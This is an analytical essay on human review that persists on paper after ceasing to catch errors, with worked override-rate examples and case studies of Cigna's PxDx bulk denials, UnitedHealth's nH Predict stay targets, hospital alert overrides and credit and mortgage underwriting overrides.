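# Human review that continues on paper after it has stopped working in automated organizations

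## What human review is for, and how to tell whether it works

In human review of automated decisions, software makes a recommendation and a person must approve it before anything takes effect. Insurers use it for claims, banks for loans, courts for bail and warrants, and armies for targets. An imaginary clerk in a licensing office opens a queue of 300 applications, each with a recommendation to grant or refuse. She can approve or reject each recommendation, and she has about ninety seconds per file. By evening she has approved 298 and rejected two, and the office has all 300 on record as decisions made by a person.

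It is surprisingly hard to establish whether the clerk did any good that day. She is the *reviewer*, the person whose approval an automated recommendation needs before it takes effect. She performs *formal review*, the human approval that a law, contract, policy or software design requires. Formal review that still takes place but hardly ever stops an error is *nominal review*. *De facto removal* is the point at which human judgment stops affecting outcomes although the formal review remains. *Formal removal* is the decision to abolish the approval step. Formal removal tends to leave a date in a statute, memo or software release, whereas de facto removal usually has no date because nobody had to decide anything.

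Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, and they judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. The reviewer's least demanding job is to take over when the system fails. A harder job is to spot wrong outputs and override them, which is the main purpose of approval queues. The hardest is to rely on the system when that is warranted and not otherwise, so that person and machine together do better than either alone.

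To catch errors, a reviewer must have the relevant facts, notice them and interpret them correctly. She also needs the authority, skill and time to act on what she finds. Gaube and colleagues warn that when these conditions aren't met, oversight may become symbolic and create an illusion of control. The organization can still have a reason to keep the review, because the person who signed off can be blamed when something goes wrong, instead of the people who designed or bought the system.

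### Formal and real authority

The clerk's position is familiar in the economics of organizations. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal has the right to choose a project, an agent investigates the options for her, and each can work to learn what the projects are worth. If the principal learns this, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent proposes. Otherwise she accepts his proposal, because a blind choice would probably be worse. She can still overrule him but has no grounds for doing so, and real authority has passed to whoever has the information.

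In this account, rubber-stamping is sensible for a principal who is uninformed. The model also gives the amount of checking that is worth her while. Let B be the value to her of her own preferred project, q the probability that the agent is informed, and α the fraction of B that she can expect from the agent's favorite project. She can expect αqB if she stays uninformed and B if she informs herself. The gain from informing herself is therefore (1 − αq)B, and she puts in effort until raising her chance of being informed any further would take more effort than that gain justifies. If the agent is always informed and the agent's choices deliver 98% of what she wants, she can gain only 2% of B by checking. Overload makes it harder for her to inform herself, and Aghion and Tirole conclude that an overloaded principal "involuntarily endorses many suboptimal projects". They also mention that outside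 members of a thesis jury who wait for the finished document before getting involved usually have to accept the thesis.

If software takes the agent's place, the model predicts that people will check less as recommendations improve and files accumulate. Two differences make the outlook worse for the clerk than for the principal. In the model, the principal gains something from losing control because an agent whom nobody overrules works harder to find good projects, but software does not work harder when a clerk stops overruling it. The principal also suffers the consequences of a bad choice herself, whereas the applicant suffers them when the clerk approves a wrong refusal.

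### What an override rate can and cannot prove

The most tempting measure of a review is the *override rate*, the share of all recommendations that reviewers reject or change. It is cheap, since the software logs every click. Its meaning depends on three other quantities, which the software does not log. Let e be the system's error rate, so that its *reliability*, meaning how often it is right on the cases it gets, is 1 − e. Let h be the *catch rate*, the share of the system's wrong recommendations that reviewers stop. And let f be the share of its correct recommendations that reviewers reject by mistake. Then:

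Override rate = e·h + (1 − e)·f

Errors that get through = e·(1 − h)

Suppose reviewers at two offices mistakenly reject 0.5% of correct recommendations. Office A's software is wrong 2% of the time, and its reviewers catch 10% of the errors. Office B's software is wrong 0.1% of the time, and its reviewers catch 90% of the errors.

| Per 10,000 cases | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 10 |
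| Errors the reviewers catch | 20 | 9 |
| Correct recommendations they reject by mistake | 49 | 50 |
| All overrides | 69 (0.7%) | 59 (0.6%) |
| Errors that get through | 180 (1.8%) | 1 (0.01%) |

A clerk in either office would reject about two files in a queue of 300, so the two offices look alike from outside, even though Office A lets through 180 times as many errors as the other.

Checking only whether the overrides were justified is even more misleading. In Office A, 20 of the 69 overrides are justified (29%), compared with 9 of 59 (15%) in Office B. An auditor who pulled only the rejected files would conclude that Office B's reviewers were worse, though they are better. The difference is in the files that reviewers approved. A random thousand approvals from Office A would contain about 18 errors, while a thousand from Office B would most likely contain none. *Data Governance for Generative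 and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements as one safeguard.

Even this audit measures only the errors that get through. To measure the catch rate, an auditor has to re-decide samples of both the approvals and the overrides, then divide the errors caught by all the errors. This takes a lot of work when the software is very reliable. Suppose Office B's reviewers slackened until they caught one error in ten instead of nine. The errors getting through would rise from one to nine per 10,000 cases, and an auditor would have to re-decide several thousand approvals to notice the change.

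An override rate is almost impossible to interpret without an error rate beside it, a problem credit analysts met some time ago. Tasche (2012), in *Bounds for rating override rates*, defines the override rate for bank ratings as the share of cases in which the expert's final grade differs from the model's proposal. He then relates it to the errors that no rating model can avoid, because nobody can fully predict which borrowers will default.

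Very high override rates can also be a sign that review isn't working. Hospital software warns clinicians about drug interactions, allergies and doses, and clinicians can dismiss the warnings. At a hospital in Hamilton, Ontario, the software displayed 850,672 medication alerts in 2023, and staff overrode 98% of them, according to Schneider, Punjani and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*. That is 980 of every 1,000 alerts, a rate with at least two possible explanations. Perhaps 980 were pointless and clinicians dismissed exactly those. Or perhaps 900 were pointless and 100 mattered, and clinicians dismissed 98% of each kind out of habit, losing 98 useful warnings.

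Research on such alerts rarely settles which reading is right. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled studies of drug-interaction alerts and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of them, but estimates of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Of the 22 systematic reviews that Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, ten gave override rates and only three gave any figure for whether the overrides were appropriate. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes a plausible mechanism for the problem, in which repeated false alarms make dismissal a habit and clinicians miss true alarms as well. However, *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review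 System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) found that in one hospital's system, mandatory-level alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped about 1%. The levels covered different kinds of problem, so the gap is not a clean measure of alert design, but it does show that these doctors didn't ignore every alert.

The habitual dismisser in the hospital and the clerk who approves everything in the office both have nearly equal values of h and f, close to one for the dismisser and close to zero for the clerk. Their responses add no information because they don't depend on whether the system is right. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, the psychologist's term for telling a real signal from noise. In such a task, what matters is how far h exceeds f, which the override rate does not measure.

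One possible cause of a low catch rate is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term to cover both following bad advice and overlooking a problem that the system failed to flag. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a way to isolate the bias in experiments by counting the correct first judgments that people abandon after seeing a wrong output. Reviewers can also miss errors because they lack the evidence to detect them. If a clerk's screen doesn't show the decisive document, training her to be more vigilant will not give her the information she needs.

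### Other kinds of evidence

*Handle time* is the time a reviewer spends, or is allowed, on one case. A short handle time can be nearly conclusive evidence that the reviewer did not read the file, for example when the file takes four minutes to read and the log records fifteen seconds. A long one is weak evidence of careful review, because the reviewer may have taken a break. Averages can also mislead. A mean of about twenty seconds might come from twenty seconds on every file, or from three seconds on routine files and half an hour on the one in a hundred that looked odd, which could be excellent practice. An investigator therefore needs the whole distribution and an independent estimate of how long the reading takes. Such figures are scarce even in medicine, where only two of the 22 reviews that Ray and colleagues examined included response times.

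Reviewers can describe what no log contains, such as what the screen showed, what quota they worked under, and what happened to a colleague who rejected too much. They cannot report their own catch rate, because they don't know which errors they missed. Their interests can also affect their accounts. A reviewer who fears liability has every reason to insist that she read each file, and one in a dispute with her employer may have reason to insist that nobody did. The reasons reviewers enter for their decisions are also testimony, and are often uninformative. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that "Will monitor" was among the most common reasons clinicians gave for dismissing drug alerts, and they learned little about alert fatigue from it.

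Reversals on appeal are useful evidence because somebody looked at the case again. If that second look was competent, every reversal is an error that got past the reviewer, and the total is the minimum number of such errors. The true number could be much higher. Suppose 20 people appeal out of 10,000 and 18 win. The 90% reversal rate is alarming, but the office could have made 18 mistakes or 1,800. People don't appeal if they have never heard of the procedure or fear that complaining will hurt them, so *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues against judging an appeal system by the number of cases it receives. Appeals also reveal wrongful refusals but not wrongful grants, because applicants don't contest mistakes in their favor.

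A related method suits work in which mistakes surface later, as bugs do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether each defect in AI-generated work was found during human review, between review and deployment, or after deployment. The share of known defects found in review gives an estimate of the catch rate. This estimate will be too high, because the total leaves out defects that nobody has found yet.

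The last method is the *planted-error test*, in which a tester slips known errors into a reviewer's normal work and counts how many the reviewer catches. It is the most direct measure of h, because the tester knows the right answer in advance. Airports have done this for years. Their X-ray machines project stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto pictures of passengers' bags and record whether the screener reacts. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1.2 million such events from 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, and compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on the projected images also did better on the covert tests. An image score one standard deviation higher went with nearly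 50% higher odds of passing. Researchers have also tried a version of the planted-error test on programmers who approve the actions of AI coding agents.

The method still requires many planted items. Buser and colleagues put the minimum for a rough comparison between screeners at about 100 planted images each, and decisions with consequences for an individual need more. By the last half-year, when most screeners scored so high that the test could hardly distinguish between them, that stricter standard required 324 images per person, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer. If 1% of the files were fakes, the clerk with 300 files a day would see three fakes daily and take about seven weeks to reach 100.

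The scores also overstate how well screeners catch real threats. In the covert tests, screeners caught 79% of the real items, less than their rate on projected images, some of which look artificial. People are worse at finding things that rarely occur, and planting errors makes errors more common. The airport put a fake threat into 2.9% of bags, far more often than real bombs turn up. If an office's software errs once in 1,000 cases and the office plants errors at a rate of 1%, about ten of every eleven errors a reviewer sees will be planted. That reviewer may well be more alert than a colleague whose queue nobody tests. Finally, the airport's system had no usable count of false alarms, so it measured h without f, and a screener who flagged every bag would have had a perfect score.

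Software faults sometimes test reviewers as planted errors would, but without putting them on guard for a test. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied call workers at a child-welfare hotline whose software had displayed miscalculated risk scores. The researchers could compare the displayed scores with the correct ones. Workers sent forward only 57% of the calls that the software wrongly marked for mandatory investigation, a lower rate than for mandatory calls as a whole. They overrode the software more often when its score was badly off, a difference that an overall override rate conceals.

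Evidence of these kinds exists for insurers, lenders, courts, benefit offices, police forces, armies and software companies, but it is usually partial and seldom includes a planted-error test. It bears on two questions. The first is whether human judgment usually lapses before an organization abolishes the review, so that abolition only formalizes what has already happened, or whether organizations also abolish reviews that were still catching errors. The second is whether reviewers stop checking software because it is nearly always right. The model of Aghion and Tirole suggests that they do, in which case the lapse might do little harm. If reviewers stop just as readily when the software is often wrong, the lapse has some other cause, and far more errors get through.

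## Insurance doctors who signed denials in bulk

An American health insurer can usually pay a claim without consulting a doctor, but many states require a doctor to review the claim before the insurer can deny it on medical grounds. The insurer employs these doctors, who are called *medical directors*. In 2023 the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that medical directors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, were signing such denials in bulk without opening patients' files. The reporters relied on internal documents and interviews with former employees.

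### How PxDx worked

Cigna calls the system PxDx, shorthand for procedure-to-diagnosis. Alan Muney, a former pediatrician whom Cigna recruited in 2010 to look for savings, built it with his team to solve a problem of cost. A denial normally went through a nurse and then a medical director, and former executives said that processing one could cost a few hundred dollars. Many routine tests cost no more than that, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay for them than to review them. PxDx made refusing them cheap as well:

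1. Cigna drew up a list that paired tests and procedures with the diagnoses for which it would accept them.
2. When a claim arrived, after the treatment, software compared the patient's diagnosis with the list. By Cigna's account, it approved matching claims automatically.
3. The software flagged mismatches for denial and sent them to a medical director.
4. The medical director signed them electronically in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.
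5. Cigna sent each patient a letter over the doctor's signature, saying that the treatment was not medically necessary.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, got such a letter about a $350 blood test that had found he was deficient in vitamin D. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though it would have been hard to document one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

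State regulators told ProPublica that they expect a medical director to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and apply medical expertise. California's regulations require a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of a claim. Maryland's law on group health plans requires the insurer's doctors to evaluate each case objectively and flexibly. The state's insurance regulator said that a doctor who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it difficult to comply. A former Cigna executive who helped conceive the program said that his group thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone" and that the company's lawyers approved it.

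### What 1.2 seconds allows

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the documents. One medical director denied about 60,000 in a single month. The table compares how long that many denials would take at the average pace and at four minutes each, the time Cigna allotted its doctors for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance.

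| | Denials | Hours at 1.2 seconds each | Hours at four minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All doctors, two months | 300,000 | 100 | 20,000 |
| One doctor, one month | 60,000 | 20 | 4,000 |

Twenty thousand hours is two months of full-time work for about 60 doctors. Cigna circulated its monthly productivity figures to just over 70, so reviewing these claims at that pace would have occupied most of them full-time. A vitamin D test may take less than four minutes to review, but even thirty seconds per claim would have added up to 2,500 hours.

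The doctors could not have reviewed many claims carefully, even if they spent almost no time on the others. At four minutes per review, the full 100 hours would have covered 1,500 claims, or one in 200, with no time left for the rest. Two former Cigna doctors also complained that the claims reached them without basic information such as the patient's race and gender, so a doctor who stopped to consider a claim would have had little information to judge it by.

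The published figures don't include how many flagged claims the doctors approved or how many the software had flagged wrongly. The share of wrong flags that the doctors caught is unknown, though it was probably close to zero. Appeals would not have revealed it either. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, and former employees said the company knew that many people would rather pay a bill of a few hundred dollars than fight it.

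Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and it denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It added that the review takes place after treatment and so never denies anyone care. Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that the company also said only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

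Most of this could be true without answering the accusation, which is about the claims left over after the software immediately pays those that match. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, as well as to facilitate payment. It also admitted denying certain services to two of the plaintiffs after PxDx reviews, one in 2016 and the other in 2023. It denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", though the label matters little to a patient whose claim was denied.

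Cigna's handling of one test is even harder to reconcile with the payment explanation. Until 2014, Cigna paid every claim for a certain test of the autonomic nervous system without looking at the file. It added the test to the PxDx list after an internal presentation, seen by ProPublica, estimated that doing so would let it deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. The change can't have been meant to speed up payment, because Cigna was already paying every claim for the test without review.

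None of this proves that the denials were medically wrong. Muney said the list identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and some of the tests were probably unnecessary. He also said that PxDx claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse" and that reviewing each one would have meant hiring many more medical directors. Cigna went directly from paying for the nerve test without review to refusing it with a doctor's signature. In such cases the doctors had not lapsed from an earlier period of careful checking, and there is no sign that they stopped looking because experience had taught them to trust the software. Cigna made the review nominal from the start because doctors' time was expensive.

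### Handle time and the slow reviewer

Cigna's medical directors also decided more expensive requests one at a time, usually after a nurse had recommended denial or been unsure. For these requests, the doctor had a file to read. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), Debby Day, who did this work from 2005 to 2022, described the pressure to read the files quickly.

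A monthly dashboard listed each doctor's output and a handle time for each kind of task. In early 2022 this was four minutes for a prior authorization, two to five minutes for most drug requests, and four and a half for a hospital discharge decision. Cigna says these were the average times its doctors took. Day and others understood them as limits. Each doctor also had a score, which the reporters could reproduce for 87% of the doctors with a simple formula:

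Score = (number of cases × allotted time per case) ÷ hours worked

A doctor who scored 70% therefore spent about five minutes and forty seconds of working time on each four-minute case. In October 2020 Cigna put Day on a performance plan that required a score of at least 70%, slightly below the median, and warned that it could fire her if she failed.

Day said she was slow because she was finding mistakes. In one file, a nurse had entered a mother's name instead of her newborn's, which would have led Cigna to refuse the baby's epilepsy evaluation. In another, a nurse had recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck when the injury was to the hip. Day asked her managers how often patients won appeals against the doctors' decisions, but said nobody would tell her. Some colleagues kept up by pasting in the nurse's denial language and moving on. Day and another former medical director said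 people at Cigna called this "click and close".

Cigna described Day as a disgruntled former employee. It said that it forbids doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation, that the reporters' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate, and that it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing. It denied that doctors' pay depended on denials or handle time. But in a 2019 email, Day's boss told her that transaction volume, the dashboard's measure of output, was a factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards. The email supports her claim that Cigna rewarded speed, but it doesn't show that Cigna rewarded denials as such. The two sides also disagree about which decision is quicker. Cigna says approvals are quicker because a denial needs a closer look and a letter, while Day and another former doctor say denials are quicker because the nurse has already written them.

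Day also said that the nurses' files were getting worse during the years her managers pressed her to speed up. If she is right, the doctors had less time to check just as checking was becoming more useful. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that people will check less when recommendations improve, but it does not include a manager who penalizes checking. Day's account, though it is mainly one person's, suggests that such a manager can lead people to check less even as recommendations get worse.

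### nH Predict and the 1% target

The dispute at UnitedHealth, the country's largest health insurer, is about software that predicts how long a patient will need to recover. In 2020 the company bought naviHealth, which manages nursing-home and rehabilitation care for Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run alternative to the public insurance program for older Americans. naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients and estimates a length of stay and a discharge date. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, investigated how staff used that date.

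Care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, follow patients through their stay, and medical directors decide whether to stop payment. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (February 2026) reported about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors. According to the company, a coordinator may approve a longer stay but may not refuse one, and must refer to a doctor any case that might end in a denial.

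The documented pressure fell on the coordinators. Internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained set a 2022 target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the days nH Predict had projected. The 2023 target was under 1%. It applied to the combined stays of a coordinator's patients, so if the software projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, the limit was 101 days. One patient with pneumonia could use up the allowance for everyone. Former coordinators said that those who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for late paperwork.

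A target like this can weaken the doctor's review indirectly, by discouraging coordinators from extending stays or arguing for an extension. The doctor then gets a file in which nobody has made the case for the patient. Some coordinators said the doctors turned down most of the extensions they did request. In 2021, staff complained that a doctor kept overruling their recommendations for further care, including for patients still on intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor answered that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager later told the reporters that the company knew of no such complaints and trained its doctors to read the whole file.

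UnitedHealth doesn't dispute that the target existed. A spokesperson said it was one of several measures, used company-wide data, and wasn't applied by managers to individual patients. In its February 2026 filing, the company said that only physicians make adverse decisions, and that they decide case by case on Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. It described the tool as a way to plan a patient's discharge, and said coordinators also use it to help set the dates on which they review whether a stay is still necessary. So even by the company's account, the prediction influences when a patient's coverage is reviewed.

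In at least one documented case, a naviHealth medical director cited the prediction in asserting that a patient no longer met Medicare's criteria. In 2019 nH Predict predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days in a nursing home. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still couldn't dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". Walter's insurer wasn't UnitedHealth, which didn't yet own naviHealth, so her case doesn't establish what UnitedHealth's doctors did afterwards.

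The patients and families suing UnitedHealth say that its coverage decisions followed the nH Predict software. In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), they allege that the company disciplined or fired employees who deviated from it. They also cite a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The rise followed the arrival of naviHealth, but the timing alone can't show how much of it was due to the software and how much to a stricter policy.

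The plaintiffs allege that patients win over 90% of appeals against denials based on nH Predict, according to a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database. In their 2026 motion, they put the reversal rate for prior-authorization denials at over 80%. UnitedHealth Group, in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), denies that the prior-authorization figure is true of its own denials and suggests that part of the allegation rests on data for the whole market. Ross and Herman reported that federal records show most denials of skilled nursing care are eventually overturned, but those records also cover other insurers.

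Only 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to The Hospitalist. If that means 0.2% of those who were denied, even a 90% reversal rate leaves the total number of wrong denials unknown. People who appeal may have unusually strong cases, so the rate doesn't show that nine in ten of all denials are mistakes.

Few patients appeal because Medicare's procedure has five stages, the first of them with the insurer itself, and a patient who stays in the nursing home in the meantime may have to pay for it. Dolores Millam lost the first two rounds, and her family owed nearly $40,000 by the time a judge ruled in her favor. Gary Bent's wife won two appeals against UnitedHealth within weeks, but received a third denial a few days after the second win and lost that appeal. Christine Huberty, a Wisconsin lawyer who represents such patients, told Ross and Herman that nobody shows her clients the algorithm's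 report. She often finds it only after filing a legal complaint.

### The lawsuits in late 2026

No court has yet decided whether either company's doctors exercised judgment. The class action against UnitedHealth began in November 2023, and in February 2025 a judge dismissed most of it because federal Medicare law overrides the state-law claims. The two surviving contract claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise to members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

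In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents on nH Predict's development, including any that show whether its makers designed it to replace physicians' decisions (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The court also ordered the company to produce performance reviews of coordinators and medical directors, which could show what happened to those who departed from the prediction. It did not decide whether nH Predict determines coverage. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to seek class certification and set a trial-ready date of around December 6, 2027.

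The California suit against Cigna has shrunk. In March 2025 the judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025), but allowed the plaintiffs to try again. He let some of them proceed with claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, the obligation to act in members' interests. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reported that he did so in view of Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. He also dismissed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs because they lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. A fourth plaintiff withdrew in August 2026.

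In *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two remaining plaintiffs and Cigna proposed a deadline of October 29, 2026 for the class certification request, with Cigna's reply due in January 2027. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by the time of the stipulation. The two sides are coordinating depositions with a parallel PxDx suit in Connecticut so that Cigna's witnesses testify only once for both cases. The court had earlier set the trial for November 30, 2027.

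### What the rules now require of the doctor

Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to judge medical necessity by each patient's circumstances, and may not rely on software that ignores them. A physician or other health professional with expertise suited to the treatment must review a case before the insurer denies it. Medicare's regulator also told Ross and Herman that an insurer may use software to predict a length of stay but may not end payment on the prediction alone.

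California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other qualified professional must decide, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. State insurance laws generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, so many workers lack these protections.

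A doctor who signs fifty mismatches in ten seconds could hardly comply with either state's law, but one who has four minutes and a nurse's draft might, at least on paper. None of these rules sets a minimum time per case, requires insurers to test how many wrong recommendations their doctors catch, or forbids the kind of productivity score that got Day into trouble.

The lawsuits and press investigations have not revealed any insurer that formally removed doctors from medical denials. Cigna and UnitedHealth both say in their defense that their doctors make the decisions. Insurers have removed people from other parts of the process where the law allows it. Cigna's software pays matching claims without a doctor, and Medicare and Medicaid automatically block payment of wrongly coded claims, though not on medical grounds. The law requires a doctor's signature on medical denials, so an insurer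 that wants to save doctors' time has to keep the signature and shorten the review.

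## Loan officers and credit scores

American banks may let software approve or refuse many loans without anyone's signature, whereas American insurers need a doctor's signature to refuse care on medical grounds. A bank that still has a person look at the score usually does so because it expects the review to be worth the cost. Banks can also see within months which borrowers are paying, which is feedback the insurers lacked.

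### Scores, cutoffs and overrides

A credit score condenses an applicant's risk into one number. In a chapter of its credit card manual that dates from 2007, the FDIC (2024), which insures American bank deposits, describes how modelers build one. They normally start with at least 1,000 past accounts that turned out well, 1,000 that turned out badly and about 750 rejected applications. They look for characteristics that separate the good accounts from the bad, such as payment history, current debt and time in the same job, and assign points to each. An applicant's points add up to the score.

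The bank then chooses a cutoff. It lends to applicants who score at or above the cutoff and refuses those below it, though some banks send applicants in a middle band of scores to a person for review. In a *high-side override*, the lender refuses an applicant who passes, perhaps because the pay stubs look forged. In a *low-side override*, it approves an applicant who fails, perhaps because she missed payments during an illness that is now over.

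The bank learns much more from one kind of override than from the other:

| | Lender approves | Lender refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Score passes | Bank sees whether the borrower repays | High-side override: bank never finds out |
| Score fails | Low-side override: bank sees whether the borrower repays | Bank never finds out |

Even with low-side overrides, a single default proves little. If one borrower in 20 defaults at the cutoff, the bank has already accepted that risk, and one such default doesn't show that the score was wrong. The bank has to compare groups. If officers approve 200 applicants who failed and ten of them default, those loans did as well as loans at the cutoff, and the officers found good borrowers whom the score had missed. If 40 default, the officers should have followed the score. To test high-side overrides in the same way, the bank would have to lend to some of the people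 its officers wanted to refuse, which could be expensive.

### When few overrides are the goal

A loan officer who overrides two recommendations in 300 may be doing what her bank wants, although the same record makes the clerk in the licensing office look negligent. The FDIC warns in its manual that a high volume of overrides is "equivalent to having no cut-off score". Overrides also make the score harder to evaluate, because officers act on information the score leaves out. Bank examiners therefore count the overrides, sort them by type, and check that managers read the override reports and track how the loans perform. The FDIC accepts a temporary rise in overrides when a bank changes systems and its staff don't yet trust the new one.

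Fair treatment is another reason to limit overrides, because an officer who makes exceptions for applicants she likes may be breaking the law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, listed "excessive overrides" among the misuses of credit scoring in a bulletin (OCC (1997)). American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models* quoted a warning that frequent overrides could mean applying different criteria to different applicants. According to an undated answer on the advice site BankersOnline, "the word on the street" was that the agency's examiners looked for discrimination when overrides exceeded 10%, though this figure wasn't in their written procedures.

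The agency withdrew the 1997 bulletin in April 2026, when it issued new guidance on models of all kinds, according to RiskTemplate's *SR 11-7 Just Got Replaced After 15 Years* (2026). But it still expects banks to control exceptions. In the OCC's *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026), a handbook for examiners, an exception is a loan approved outside the bank's lending policy, for instance to someone whose credit score is too low. Banks commonly cap such loans as a share of their portfolio or capital, and some track them by loan officer. The agency doesn't consider zero exceptions ideal, because a bank with none may have a policy so loose or vague that no loan violates it. It recommends comparing how exceptions and other loans perform. That comparison is a sensible test of low-side overrides, but it can't test refusals.

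A low override rate in a bank could therefore also mean that managers won't let their officers disagree with the score. In that case the bank has taken away some of what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, and the low rate isn't due to officers becoming careless.

### How often mortgage lenders depart from the software

In the early 1990s, people still did most of the work of judging American mortgage applications. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, introduced automated underwriting systems in the mid-1990s. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages for many borrowers with small down payments, also has one. These systems estimate the risk of default and check whether the loan meets the program's rules.

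Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending*, describe how people and software now divide the work. A loan officer helps the applicant with the forms and documents but doesn't make the final credit decision. The lender enters the application into the automated system, and an underwriter in a separate department decides after seeing the system's recommendation, which she can depart from. Nearly 90% of the applications for standard 30-year loans that the researchers considered for their main analysis had gone through one of the three systems.

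The researchers examined almost nine million such applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders denied about 7% of those that the software recommended accepting, and about 60% of those that it didn't. Applied to 1,000 typical applications, these rounded rates give:

| Per 1,000 applications | Lender approves | Lender denies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software accepts | 874 | 66 | 940 |
| Software does not accept | 24 | 36 | 60 |
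| Total | 898 | 102 | 1,000 |

Lenders and software disagreed on 90 applications, or 9%. The lender was stricter in nearly three-quarters of these cases, but lenders also approved 40% of the applicants whom the software had not recommended. It therefore seems unlikely that underwriters were signing whatever the software gave them.

The 9% still overstates how often an underwriter reviewed a file and disagreed with the recommendation. Some applicants passed the software's assessment but couldn't document their income, or the appraiser valued the house below the agreed price. Checking these things stops bad loans, but it doesn't require an underwriter to disagree with the software about risk. Lenders also impose *overlays*, standards stricter than the software's. A lender that refuses everyone with a score below 640 will override many recommendations by applying a rule someone wrote earlier,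 without anybody exercising judgment about a particular applicant.

Overlays seem to affect denials a great deal. Among White applicants with similar credit scores, debts and software recommendations, the denial rate was about 13 percentage points higher at the strictest third of lenders than at the most lenient third. Bhutta and colleagues also found that stricter lenders' loans tended to perform better than the borrowers' observed risk would predict. Strictness therefore probably screens out some risk that the software misses, although nobody can say how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid their loans.

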